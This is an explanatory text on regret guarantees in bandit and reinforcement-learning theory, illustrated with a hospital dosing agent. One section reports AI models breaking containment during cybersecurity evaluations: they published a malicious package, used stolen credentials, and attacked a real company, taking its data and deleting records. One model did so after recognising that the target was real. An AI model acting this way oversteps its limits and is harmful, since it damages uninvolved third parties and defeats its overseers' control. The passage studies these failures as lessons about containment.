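A second theorem in the same paper covers the same algorithm without assuming recoverability. In every environment of the class, including those with traps, the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value still available shrinks to zero in expectation. For an agent in Hell, the gap is exactly zero whatever it does, because the best value still available there is zero. Leike and colleagues write that all actions in a trap are "equally bad and thus optimal". They add that an agent with this property has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

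Some definitions of regret share this weakness because they place the comparator in the states that the agent reached and measure how much more it would have earned there. An agent that presses the wrong button then has a regret of 1 for the first step and none afterwards, although it has lost T in reward. Plaut and colleagues describe this as defining regret relative to prior errors. Jaksch and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where future reward counts for nothing, any policy that always takes the largest immediate reward has zero regret on its own path, even if it never reaches the states with large rewards. Their own bound avoids the problem because it compares the learner with an optimal policy that follows its own path, not the learner's.

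The developer's formula for the dosing agent does not avoid this problem. It compares the agent with the best rule in Π on the patients x_1, ..., x_T whom the agent treated, in the condition they arrived in. Suppose the agent gives a strong antibiotic to each of the first 1,000 patients, and resistant bacteria take hold in the ward. The average loss of the best available dose then rises permanently from 0.10 to 0.30. If the agent always picks the best remaining dose, its regret on the other 999,000 patients is zero, because every rule in Π is evaluated against the same resistant bacteria. The extra loss on those patients is 199,800, and a regret bound of 1,000 does not limit it.

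### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a definition that counts this loss. They let the loss at round t depend on every action so far, and write it f_t(x_1, ..., x_t). Suppose the learner plays X_1, ..., X_T and the comparator always plays y. Standard regret is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},\,y)\Big],$$

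while policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big] - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Each formula uses the comparator that did best. The first changes only the current action to the comparator's and keeps the learner's past actions. Arora and colleagues describe this as an impossible situation, in which the world reacts to the learner's actions while the learner secretly plays others. The second has the comparator play y from the beginning and counts the consequences. In the antibiotic example, the comparator's ward would then have no resistant bacteria, and the agent's regret would include the 199,800.

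An algorithm can even achieve low standard regret by making every choice worse. Suppose that after one action, every choice in the next round has a loss of 1. A learner that keeps repeating this action incurs the maximum loss in almost every round, but so does every comparator in the first formula, so the regret stops growing. They write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) states that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts to the learner.

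Their first theorem is Heaven or Hell in another form. Suppose a learner has two actions and is more likely to play y first. The environment sets every later loss to 1 if the first action was y, and to 0 otherwise. Later choices don't affect the loss, so standard regret is zero. But the learner's expected loss over T rounds is about T/2 or more, while a comparator that always plays the other action loses nothing. Such an environment exists for every learner, so none can guarantee sublinear policy regret in general.

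A guarantee becomes possible if the environment has a limited memory, so that the loss depends only on the current action and the last m. The method is to play each action for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and to give the original algorithm only the block's average loss. The first m rounds of a block may suffer from earlier choices, but the rest do not. If the original algorithm's standard regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the new algorithm's policy regret is at most

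$$\tau\,R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Limited memory plays the same role here as recoverability, and the guarantee weakens the longer damage lasts. Suppose the dosing agent's regret bound of √T holds even when patients' responses adapt to its past choices. With the best block length, the formula then bounds policy regret over a million patients at about 41,000 if damage wears off after 10 patients, and about 204,000 if it takes 1,000. If it takes 100,000, the bound exceeds a million and guarantees nothing.

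Plaut and colleagues split the regret of a path-following comparator into two parts. State-based regret measures how much worse the agent's states are than the comparator's, and action-based regret measures how much worse the agent acts in the states it has reached. In the antibiotic example, the entire regret of 199,800 is state-based. A theorem about standard regret places a limit only on the action-based part.

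### When regret does bound the chance of a trap

A regret bound can limit the chance of falling into a trap if the comparator is optimal and follows its own path. The argument treats the whole deployment as one process of T steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Let V_t(s) be the most reward that any policy can expect from step t to the end, starting in state s, and let Q_t(s, a) be the most it can expect if its first action is a. The difference

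$$g_t \;=\; V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t, a_t)$$

is the optimal value that the agent loses by its action at step t. It is zero for an optimal action and never negative.

The agent's expected shortfall from step t onward equals g_t plus its expected shortfall from step t + 1 onward. Applying this at every step gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big].$$

*Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) derives the identity in this way for episodic problems, and *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) proves a version in which the reference can be any optimal policy. The sum runs over the agent's own states, as in the flawed definitions, but each g_t includes all the later reward lost by taking the action, so pressing the wrong button gives g_1 = T.

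Now let a trap be an action that loses at least c units of reward for every step that remains. If the agent takes one in the first half of the run, at least T/2 steps remain, so the action costs at least cT/2. All the other terms in the sum are zero or more. The expected regret is therefore at least cT/2 times the chance that the agent takes a trap in the first half, which gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{trap in the first half}) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{cT/2}.$$

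If c = 1 and the expected regret over a million steps is at most 1,000, the chance is at most 0.2%. For milder traps, it is at most 2% when c = 0.1 and at most 20% when c = 0.01.

This is consistent with the earlier result for the chemical plant, because the operator now counts losses differently. In that example, an explosion added only 1 to the total loss, so a bound of √T did not limit the chance of an explosion at all. Here, the operator records a loss of 1 for every step the plant is in ruins, so an early explosion adds hundreds of thousands. Counting this way makes a bound of √T much more valuable, but also much harder to prove because the model now contains a trap.

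In Heaven or Hell, a coin flip has a regret of T/2, so no theorem can provide the small regret that the argument needs in both worlds. The agent must have some information before it acts. Plaut and colleagues list work in which the agent knows in advance exactly which actions cause catastrophe, and other work in which it starts with a fully safe policy and also has resets. An agent can also get information by asking a mentor.

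### Limits of the argument

The inequality covers the first half of the run because entering a trap later adds less regret. The limits below assume c = 1 and an expected regret of at most 1,000.

| Steps left when the agent takes the trap | Limit on the chance |
|---|---|
| 500,000 or more | 0.2% |
| 100,000 or more | 1% |
| 10,000 or more | 10% |
| 1,000 or more | 100% |

The last row sets no limit, because an agent that is certain to destroy the plant with 1,000 steps to go has a regret of only 1,000. The horizon often comes from a contract or from the mathematics, while the operator expects the plant to stand for decades after it.

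The comparator also has to be optimal. Suppose it is a trusted protocol that earns 0.5 per step, or 500,000 in all. An agent that earns 0.6 per step for 833,000 steps, then falls into a trap and earns nothing for the last sixth of the run, collects 499,800. Its regret is only 200 because its early gains over the protocol offset almost all of its later losses. This cannot happen against an optimal comparator, because then no g_t is negative.

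The argument also applies only to harm that lowers the recorded reward. If the dosing agent exposes every patient's medical records and the loss function counts only clinical outcomes, the exposure has c = 0, and the optimal comparator might expose the records too. If an action damages the system that records losses so that it no longer registers deaths, an optimal policy for the recorded reward may well choose that action, and an agent that avoids it then incurs regret.

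### When a containment assumption fails

The bound must also hold in the environment where the agent runs. This is the hardest condition to check, because people can believe for months that a system is sealed off or resets cleanly when it does not. Tests of AI systems in simulated environments depend on a similar belief, that the simulation is closed and the effects of the system's actions end with the run, much as they end at the reset in an episodic theorem.

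Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which this belief was false. The company had given its Claude models exercises in breaking into a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of data. It told them in the prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Closing the test environment could not undo these actions.

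These incidents are an illustration, not a test of any regret theorem, because Anthropic was not relying on one and the models were not running an algorithm like UCRL2. But the reasoning behind the tests had the same structure as a theorem with resets. To measure the models' full capabilities, Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that come with its released products. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) calls this practice "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

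The failure went beyond containment. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated, and that they had acted recklessly. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

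The open connection was also hard to notice. In its first review, Anthropic covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organizations' systems, about one in 23,500. It missed another incident, from January 2026, which it found only in August.

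## Average regret and the regret of a single run

Anthropic found incidents in about one in 23,500 test runs. Failures that rare barely change the average regret over all runs, and an expected regret bound limits only that average. The hospital will deploy its dosing agent only once, so the third check is whether the bound limits the regret of that one run.

Two algorithms can have the same average regret but very different regret in a single run. In an invented example, two algorithms each make 10,000 decisions, with a loss between 0 and 1 on each decision, and are compared with a comparator that loses nothing. The steady algorithm has a regret of exactly 100 in every run. The erratic algorithm has no regret in 99% of runs and a regret of 10,000, the largest possible, in the remaining 1%, so its average regret is also 100.

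| | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 100 | 100 |
| Lowest ceiling that holds in 99% of runs | 100 | 0 |
| Lowest ceiling that holds in 99.9% of runs | 100 | 10,000 |

The two algorithms have the same expected regret. The erratic one looks better when judged by the 99% ceiling, although it is the only one that can lose everything.

### Converting one kind of bound into the other

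Suppose the expected regret is at most E and regret is never negative. The runs with a regret of x or more contribute at least x times their probability to the average, so x · P(R_T ≥ x) ≤ E. Setting x = E/δ gives Markov's inequality in the form

$$\mathbb{P}\big(R_T \ge E/\delta\big) \;\le\; \delta.$$

An expected bound of E therefore gives a ceiling of E/δ at confidence 1 − δ. The erratic algorithm reaches this ceiling exactly, with E = 100, δ = 0.01 and E/δ = 10,000, so a tighter one would require more information about the algorithm. If the developer's √T is an expected bound, the hospital can be 99% confident only that regret will stay below 100,000. At 99.9% the ceiling is a million, which is vacuous. The earlier limit on the chance of a trap came from the same reasoning.

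As with that limit, the comparator has to be optimal, because pseudo-regret against a weaker one can be negative. An agent could beat a hospital's existing protocol by 100 in 99% of runs and do worse than it by 9,900 in the other 1%. Its expected regret against the protocol would be zero, and Markov's inequality would not apply.

In the other direction, suppose regret exceeds B with probability at most δ. Runs below the ceiling add at most B to the average, and the others can each lose at most T, so

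$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \;\le\; B + \delta T.$$

The erratic algorithm meets this limit too, with B = 0. For a fixed δ the second term grows in proportion to T, so a high-probability bound does not by itself imply sublinear expected regret. Over a million decisions with δ = 0.01, the second term is 10,000, ten times the developer's √T. The usual remedy is to set δ = 1/T, which reduces the term to 1. This increases B modestly if B depends on δ only through a logarithm, as in the UCBVI-BF formula.

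Some algorithms take δ as an input, though, so changing δ changes the algorithm. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025) point out in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* that a theorem for one δ bounds the regret distribution at only one point. They argue that safety-critical uses such as healthcare need a bound on the tail of the distribution, which is P(R_T > x) as a function of x, for every large x.

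### Heavy tails in optimal algorithms

One might hope that good algorithms are more like the steady one. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that many of the best are not. They studied algorithms that meet Lai and Robbins's lower limit on expected regret exactly, which include Thompson sampling and a refined upper confidence bound method called KL-UCB. For broad families of rewards, such as normal distributions with a known variance, the regret of every such algorithm satisfies

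$$\frac{\log \mathbb{P}(R_T > x)}{\log x} \;\to\; -1$$

as T grows, for all x from any fixed power T^a (with a between 0 and 1) up to a constant fraction of T. On a logarithmic scale, then, the chance of a regret above x is about 1/x. The theorem fixes the exponent but not the constants or logarithmic factors, so any figure computed from it is only a rough order of magnitude.

By Markov's inequality, an algorithm with expected regret of order log T has regret above cT with probability at most of order (log T)/T. The tail that Fan and Glynn found is about as heavy as this bound allows, and it occurs in every environment of the family, not only in ones constructed to be bad.

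Suppose two doses have normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and means that differ by 0.1. Formulas from Fan and Glynn's earlier work give a typical regret of about 276 after a million patients, with a spread of about 105 (one standard deviation). A regret of 50,000 has a probability of very roughly one in a million. If the whole distribution followed a bell curve with that spread, such a regret would be more than 470 standard deviations out and its probability would be negligible. These rare runs dominate the variance. The mean of the squared regret grows nearly in proportion to the number of patients, T, while mean regret grows only as log T.

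In a deployment of 10,000 patients, the chance of giving most of them the worse dose is closer to one in 10,000 than to the one in a million that a single hospital might accept. A longer deployment lowers this chance but raises the resulting loss by about the same factor.

### How an algorithm abandons the best action

Large regret usually starts with bad luck. If the first few patients on the better dose happen to do badly, the algorithm rates that dose as inferior and rarely tries it again, so it collects too little new data to correct the mistake.

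The exponent comes from a short calculation. Let the better dose have mean reward μ₁ and the other μ₂, and let d(m, μ) measure how hard it is to mistake an arm with mean m for one with mean μ. The chance that the first n rewards from the better dose look like those of an arm with a mean m below μ₂ is about exp(−n·d(m, μ₁)). An optimized algorithm uses an arm that looks this bad only about log T / d(m, μ₂) times in the whole run, so the bad luck has to last only that long. Substituting this number for n gives

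$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the algorithm abandons the better dose}) \;\approx\; T^{-d(m,\mu_1)/d(m,\mu_2)}.$$

For normal rewards with variance σ², d(m, μ) is (m − μ)²/(2σ²). With μ₁ = 0.1 and μ₂ = 0, the ratio in the exponent is 1.21 for m = −1 and 1.02 for m = −10, and it approaches 1 as m falls. An extremely bad early result is less likely for each patient than a moderately bad one, but fewer of them are needed before the algorithm stops assigning the better treatment.

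Overrating the worse dose could also cause large regret, but this is far less likely. The algorithm keeps using a dose it overrates, so that dose's lucky results would have to continue for a number of patients proportional to T, and the chance of that falls exponentially in T. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the average reward recorded for the inferior arm is close to its true mean. A hospital that audited such a run would find accurate figures for the dose in use and only a few old results for the one it should be using.

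With more than two doses, if the algorithm settles on a wrong one, it is most likely the second-best. For rewards in these families, the chance that it uses the second-best dose more than x times is about 1/x. Under KL-UCB, the chance for the third-best dose falls at least about as fast as 1/x², because both of the better doses have to give poor early results by chance. This is somewhat reassuring if the second-best dose is nearly as good as the best.

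### Bernoulli rewards and other exceptions

Some kinds of reward have lighter tails. A Bernoulli reward is either 0 or 1, for example 1 if the patient survives. Early results then cannot be worse than a string of zeros, which limits how quickly bad luck can mislead the algorithm. For KL-UCB, the exponent is

$$-\frac{\log(1-\mu_1)}{\log(1-\mu_2)}.$$

With success rates of 50% and 40%, the exponent is −1.36. It gets closer to −1 as the two rates get closer together. Fan and Glynn show that every family they consider contains environments with exponents arbitrarily close to −1. Rare harms can produce exponents near −1. For example, if one dose kills 1 patient in 10,000 and another kills 2 in 10,000, the success rates are 0.9999 and 0.9998 and the exponent is −1.08.

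Panda and Agrawal extend the analysis to rewards outside simple one-parameter families. For a generalized version of KL-UCB, they prove that the tail is no heavier than about 1/x. When x is a fixed power of T, Markov's inequality already gives this for the second-best arm. Their theorem also covers much smaller values of x and gives faster decay for arms ranked third or lower. They find the exact exponent when rewards take only finitely many known values. For rewards that can follow any distribution between 0 and 1, which is the natural model for the dosing agent, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. The tail may therefore be lighter than 1/x, but nobody has proved by how much.

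### Slightly wrong assumptions about the rewards

KL-UCB for normal rewards requires their variance as an input. Fan and Glynn show that if the designer assumes σ² and the true variance is σ₀², the exponent becomes −σ²/σ₀². If the true variance is twice the assumed variance, the exponent is −1/2, and the chance of a very large regret over a million patients rises from around one in a million to around one in a thousand. Expected regret then grows at least about as fast as √T, so the logarithmic guarantee fails even though the rewards are still normal and independent.

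Dependence between successive rewards has a similar effect. If the variance is right but each reward from a dose has a correlation of β₀ with the one before it, the tail is at least as heavy as the exponent −(1 − β₀)/(1 + β₀) implies. For a correlation of 0.5, that exponent is −1/3. In one of the paper's examples, rewards are 0 or 1, and the better arm succeeds 80% of the time and the other 70%. The exponent is −1.34 if results are independent, but −0.58 if the better arm succeeds with probability 0.875 after a success and 0.5 after a failure. Hospital data could easily show such runs of good and bad results, for instance when an infection spreads through a ward.

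These theorems describe what happens as T goes to infinity, so Fan and Glynn also ran simulations at finite horizons. In one set, two arms had normal rewards with means of 0.1 and 0, and the algorithm assumed a variance of 1 while the true variance ranged from 1 to 4. They estimated how often the worse arm received at least 80% of the plays, and the exponents approached the predicted −1/σ₀². Simulations with Bernoulli rewards over 3,400 to 10,000 steps also agreed with the theory, so heavy tails are already present at horizons a real deployment could reach.

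### What more exploration buys

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. In the upper confidence bound score described earlier, this means multiplying the constant α in the exploration bonus by 1 + b. An arm that has had bad luck then gets more retries, so the bad luck has to last longer to cause large regret. The tail exponent changes from −1 to −(1 + b), and expected regret rises by a factor of 1 + b.

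In the example of two doses with normal rewards, setting b = 1 doubles typical regret from about 276 to about 553, but reduces the chance of a huge regret from around one in a million to around one in 10¹². The extra exploration also protects against assuming too small a variance, because expected regret stays logarithmic for true variances up to (1 + b)σ², here twice the assumed value.

Fan and Glynn prove that any algorithm whose tail exponent is −(1 + b) or lower throughout a class of environments must use inferior arms at least 1 + b times as often as the Lai–Robbins limit requires. The hospital must therefore give more patients the worse dose in every run to make it much less likely that nearly all of them receive it. That seems worthwhile if the worse dose is only slightly worse, but if a single use could be fatal, the extra exploration is itself dangerous.

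### The trade-off between expectation and tail

Extra exploration by a constant factor still leaves a tail that falls only as a power of x. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, worked out how much expected regret an algorithm has to accept for a tail that falls exponentially. Suppose its expected regret in any fixed environment grows no faster than T^β, ignoring logarithmic factors. The fastest possible decline in the chance of a large regret x is then about

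$$e^{-T^{\beta}} \text{ if the algorithm knows } T \text{ in advance}, \qquad e^{-x^{\beta}} \text{ if it does not},$$

again up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. An algorithm with logarithmic expected regret has β = 0, which rules out exponential decline. With β = 1/2, expected regret can grow as √T in easy environments as well as hard ones, and the tail can be very light.

Knowing the horizon T helps because the algorithm can be cautious from the start. An algorithm that does not know T has to perform well at every shorter horizon, so early on it explores only as much as a short run would justify. For β = 1/2, a million steps and a regret of 10,000, the exponent is of order 1,000 if the horizon is known and 100 if it is not.

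A second limit applies in the worst environment for each horizon. If worst-case expected regret is of order √T, the probability of regret above x can fall no faster than about exp(−x/√T). Earlier work showed that √T worst-case regret is compatible with light tails, while logarithmic regret in every fixed environment is not. An algorithm with a logarithmic regret guarantee may therefore be riskier than one with a √T guarantee.

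Simchi-Levi and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches these limits. It uses each remaining arm in turn and drops an arm once its upper confidence bound is below another arm's lower confidence bound. The confidence intervals are much wider than usual early on, so a short run of bad luck cannot eliminate the best arm.

Their theorem states its constants, so the hospital can calculate the bound. With two doses, a million patients, losses between 0 and 1, β = 1/2, worst-case regret of order √T, and both tuning constants equal to 1, the chance that regret exceeds 50,000 is at most about 1 in 8 million, and the chance that it exceeds 100,000 is below 1 in 10²¹. Applying Markov's inequality to a bound of 1,000 on expected regret would show only that the chance of exceeding 100,000 is at most 1%. But the theorem gives no information about the chance of exceeding regrets below about 27,000,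 so it limits the chance of a disastrous run without showing that a typical run goes well.

### Tails in episodic problems

Khodadadian and Moharrami carry the idea over to episodic Markov decision processes. Their main algorithm resembles UCBVI, but its exploration bonus grows with a power K^β of the number of episodes instead of a logarithm. H, S and A have the same meaning as in the UCBVI-BF bound, and c > 0 is a tuning constant. Their analysis also needs a gap g, which is the smallest expected loss from any suboptimal action in any state. For x above H + m, one form of their bound for an algorithm that knows K is

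$$\mathbb{P}(R_K \ge x) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{3\,(x-H-m)^2}{4H(H+1)(2H+1)K}\right) + SAHK\,e^{-2cK^{\beta}},$$

$$m = \frac{128\,H^3SA\left(\tfrac12 S\ln 2 + cK^{\beta}\right)}{g}.$$

The first term falls as fast as the tail of a bell curve once x is well above m. The second term, which does not depend on x, covers runs in which the algorithm's estimates of the environment go badly wrong, and the analysis gives no guarantee for those runs. Raising β shrinks the second term but increases m, and with it the bound on expected regret.

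In the hospital-stay example, let c = 1, β = 0.2 and g = 1. After a million stays, the second term is below 1 in 100,000, but m is about 1.24 × 10⁸, twelve times the largest possible regret, so the bound is vacuous. The bound becomes informative at about 21 million stays, much sooner than the 2 × 10¹⁰ for UCBVI-BF. However, this relies on the generous assumption that every wrong dose loses at least a tenth of a stay's maximum reward. With g = 0.01, the bound becomes informative only at about 6 billion stays.

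### Several equally good actions

In some problems, nearly optimal expected regret requires something like the erratic algorithm at the start of this section. Suppose 99 of 100 drugs work equally well and one is worse. An algorithm that picks two drugs at random and then runs a standard bandit method on that pair includes the worse drug in only 2% of runs. In the other 98%, its regret is zero. Its expected regret is therefore 2% of what the standard method would incur on a pair with one bad drug, even though it learns nothing in most runs.

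*Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of this sampling method is nearly optimal in expectation. If A of the K actions are optimal, the best achievable worst-case expected regret is of order (K − A)√T/√(KA), up to logarithms. The paper also proves that this rate cannot hold with high probability when A is close to K. If more than half of the actions are optimal, then for any algorithm with nearly optimal expected regret there is an environment where its regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, with probability at least (K − A)/(32K). For the hundred drugs, this lower bound is 1 in 3,200.

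The constants in this lower bound are so small that, even on the most favorable reading, it guarantees a regret of only about 1.2 in those unlucky runs over a million steps. The bound describes how regret grows and does not show that any particular deployment will go badly. It does show that an improvement in expected regret can come entirely from making bad runs rarer but no less bad.

### The average over the worst runs

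A high-probability bound ignores how bad the excluded runs are. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, measures this directly. It is the average regret over the worst fraction w of runs, or formally

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_w(R) \;=\; \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{w}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

When w = 1, the measure covers all runs and equals ordinary expected regret, which is 100 for both the steady and the erratic algorithm. Over the worst 5% of runs, the steady algorithm still averages 100, but the erratic one averages 2,000, because a fifth of those runs have a regret of 10,000 and the rest have none. Over the worst 1%, the erratic algorithm averages 10,000.

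Bongole and colleagues give a conversion that extends the one derived above. If regret can never exceed T and exceeds B with probability at most δ, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_w(R) \;\le\; B + \frac{\delta T}{w}.$$

A theorem with δ = 0.01 therefore does not usefully limit the average over the worst 1% of runs, because the second term alone equals T. Limiting that average requires a δ much smaller than w. Bongole and colleagues choose δ = w/T, which makes the second term 1, and apply the result to UCBVI-BF. For a million hospital stays and w = 0.01, the bound was already vacuous at δ = 0.01, and this choice makes it about two and a half times as large.

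They also prove that, when runs are averaged over the least favorable prior, no algorithm can bring CVaR below a level that grows as √(K log(1/(4w))), where K is the number of episodes and w is below 1/4. With ten steps per episode, five actions and a million episodes, this lower bound is about 7,400 for the worst 1% of runs and 11,500 for the worst 0.01%. The slow increase is encouraging because it does not rule out algorithms whose worst runs are not much worse than their ordinary ones. For a fixed number of states, the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in the number of episodes, up to logarithms, but their dependence on w differs by a factor of √log(1/w).

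### Many copies of one agent

Suppose 100,000 hospitals each deploy a copy of the dosing agent, with a theorem that holds at δ = 0.01. Up to 1,000 copies can be expected to exceed the ceiling, and the theorem does not limit how bad those runs are. For one hospital, δ is a 1% risk, but for a manufacturer or regulator it is closer to a forecast of the share of hospitals that will have a bad run.

Even very rare failures matter at this scale. If each copy treats 10,000 patients with an optimized algorithm whose regret exceeds x with probability about 1/x, the chance that a given copy mostly uses the worse dose is very roughly 1 in 10,000. This would happen at about ten hospitals. Doubling the exploration would cut the chance for each copy to around 1 in 100 million, and it would probably not happen at any hospital.

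If the copies fail independently, the number of copies above the ceiling will be close to its expected value. With a failure probability of exactly 1%, that number averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 31. The manufacturer can then plan for the failures. The expected bound also becomes useful, because total regret across so many independent copies will be near its average. Relying on an expected bound is most justified in this case, provided that the losses in a single hospital are tolerable.

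But the copies may all fail for the same reason. If they learn from one pool of data, the same unlucky early results can lead every copy to abandon the better dose, and the 100,000 deployments are effectively a single run. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that no copy exceeds the ceiling and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of copies that exceed it is still 1,000, and the theorem still holds for each copy with δ = 0.01.

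A manufacturer that wants to be 99% sure that all 100,000 copies stay below the ceiling can ask for a bound with δ = 0.01/100,000, or one in ten million, for each copy. The chances of failure then add up to at most 1%, even if the failures are linked. Compared with δ = 0.01, the ceiling is 3.5 times as high if it grows in proportion to log(1/δ), but about 100,000 times as high if the tail falls as 1/x, which makes it vacuous for any horizon in this section.

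A smaller δ protects only against bad luck within the theorem's assumptions. If outcomes vary more than the designers assumed, the guarantee can fail for all 100,000 copies at once.

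## Bayesian regret when the prior is wrong

The copies may all assume the same prior. Suppose the developer's figure of 1,000 is a Bayesian bound, which averages regret over possible hospitals, weighted by their prior probability. The agent will work in one real hospital, so the fourth check is how much weight the prior gives to hospitals like that one.

### From the average to one hospital

Let B be the Bayesian bound, μ the prior, and p the prior probability of the true environment M*. Expected regret against an optimal comparator is never negative, so dropping every other environment from the average can only lower it:

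$$p\,\mathbb{E}_{M^*}[R_T] \;\le\; \sum_{M}\mu(M)\,\mathbb{E}_M[R_T] \;\le\; B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{M^*}[R_T] \;\le\; \frac{B}{p}.$$

With B = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the limit is a million, which is also the largest loss possible over a million decisions. With p = 0, the argument gives no limit. A prior spread continuously over all possible death rates gives each exact rate a probability of zero, so the argument limits only the average regret over a range of rates.

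An agent can reach this limit. Suppose the developer estimates that in one hospital in a thousand, most patients carry a gene variant that makes the usual doses toxic. If an agent loses everything in such a hospital and has no regret anywhere else, its Bayesian regret is exactly 1,000. The arithmetic is the same as in Markov's inequality, but such a hospital would get this result every time it deployed the agent, not just through bad luck in a single run.

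The estimate could also be wrong for hospitals in general. If the variant is common in 5% of them instead of 0.1%, the average regret is 50,000. If the true share of each kind of hospital is at most c times its prior probability, the average regret is at most cB. The limit B/p applies when all hospitals are of one kind with prior probability p, so c = 1/p.

### Thompson sampling

Most results on wrong priors concern Thompson sampling, the algorithm that came out of Thompson's work on clinical trials. In a bandit problem it repeats four steps:

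1. Draw one model of the environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, which at the start are the prior.
2. Choose the action that is best under that model.
3. Observe the reward.
4. Update the beliefs by Bayes' rule: multiply each model's probability by the probability that the model gave to this reward, then rescale so that the total is 1.

The chance of choosing an action therefore equals the current probability that it is best. If the agent is 90% sure that dose A is better than dose B, the next patient has a 10% chance of getting dose B. The agent has no separate exploration bonus, so the prior determines how much it explores at first.

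A confident prior makes the Bayesian bound smaller. Let h be the entropy of the prior over which action is best, which is log K if all K actions are equally likely to be best and 0 if one is certain to be best. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) cites a Bayesian bound of order √(hKT). With the constant from *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the bound is √(hKT/2). The table applies this bound to two doses and a million patients, where the designer considers two models that recommend different doses.

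| Prior probability of the less likely model | Bayesian bound | Limit on regret if that model is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 833 | 1,665 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 89,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4 | none |

The smallest Bayesian bound gives the least protection if the prior is wrong. A designer who is certain which dose is best gets a Bayesian regret of zero, because the agent always uses that dose and the average includes no hospital where another dose is better. A hospital that compares two products by their Bayesian bounds could choose the one whose designer was more overconfident.

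### The cost of a poor prior

Dividing by p can be too pessimistic for Thompson sampling. Liu and Li worked out the exact dependence in a small case with two actions, two models, and rewards between 0 and 1, assuming that no single observation can shift the odds between the models by more than a fixed factor. With p again the prior probability of the true model, the regret in that environment is at most of order

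$$\sqrt{T/p}\ \text{ for a poor prior}, \qquad \sqrt{(1-p)\,T}\ \text{ for a good one (p close to 1)}.$$

Over a million patients, ignoring constants, the first is about 31,600 for p = 0.001 and the second about 32 for p = 0.999.

They also proved lower bounds of the same order, using examples that show how the damage happens. In the example for a poor prior, dose B succeeds half the time under both models. Dose A succeeds slightly more than half the time under the true model and slightly less under the false one. Only trials of dose A help tell the two models apart, and an agent whose prior strongly favors the false model rarely gives dose A.

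For p = 0.001 and a million patients, the two success rates for dose A are 51.1% and 48.9%. The agent starts by giving dose A to one patient in 1,000. At that rate it would collect about 1,000 trials in the whole deployment, but it takes about 7,000 to bring the odds between the models to even. The agent therefore probably spends most of the run on the worse dose, which would cost up to 11,200. (The theorem itself guarantees a regret of only about 133 here, because its constant is very small.)

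The problem is too little evidence more than misleading evidence. Liu and Li prove that if the true model starts with probability p and has probability p_t at step t, the expected value of 1/p_t stays at 1/p. By Markov's inequality, the chance that p_t is below a tenth of its starting value at any given step is then at most 10%. Bayes' rule therefore seldom lowers the agent's belief in the true model sharply, but it can't help much if the agent hardly ever takes the informative action.

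Non-Bayesian methods can have the same problem. Liu and Li compare Thompson sampling with EXP4, an adversarial bandit algorithm that can take prior weights as input, and find the same worst-case dependence on p up to logarithmic factors.

### Small errors in the prior

A developer with good data might reply that its prior is nearly right. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to the same event. Suppose that nature draws the environment from one prior while Thompson sampling uses another at distance ε. For average rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of H steps, the error changes the total expected reward by at most

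$$2H^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound grows with the square of H because errors build up over the steps. At any given step, the agent with the right prior and the agent with the wrong prior choose differently with an average probability of at most 2ε. The chance that they choose differently at least once in H steps is therefore at most 2Hε, and after that the agent with the wrong prior can lose up to H.

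With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the two priors never disagree about the probability of any event by more than a tenth of a percentage point, but the formula gives a limit of 2,000, which is vacuous because the total reward can't exceed 1,000. With ε = 0.00001, the limit is 20. For the dosing agent's million decisions, the formula is informative only if ε is below one in two million.

Such accuracy is hard to get from data. Simchowitz and colleagues also study how to estimate a prior from earlier tasks, which for the dosing agent could be deployments in other hospitals. For a standard family of priors on success rates, the number of earlier tasks in their theorem is proportional to 1/ε². An error of 0.00001 therefore requires ten billion tasks times a constant.

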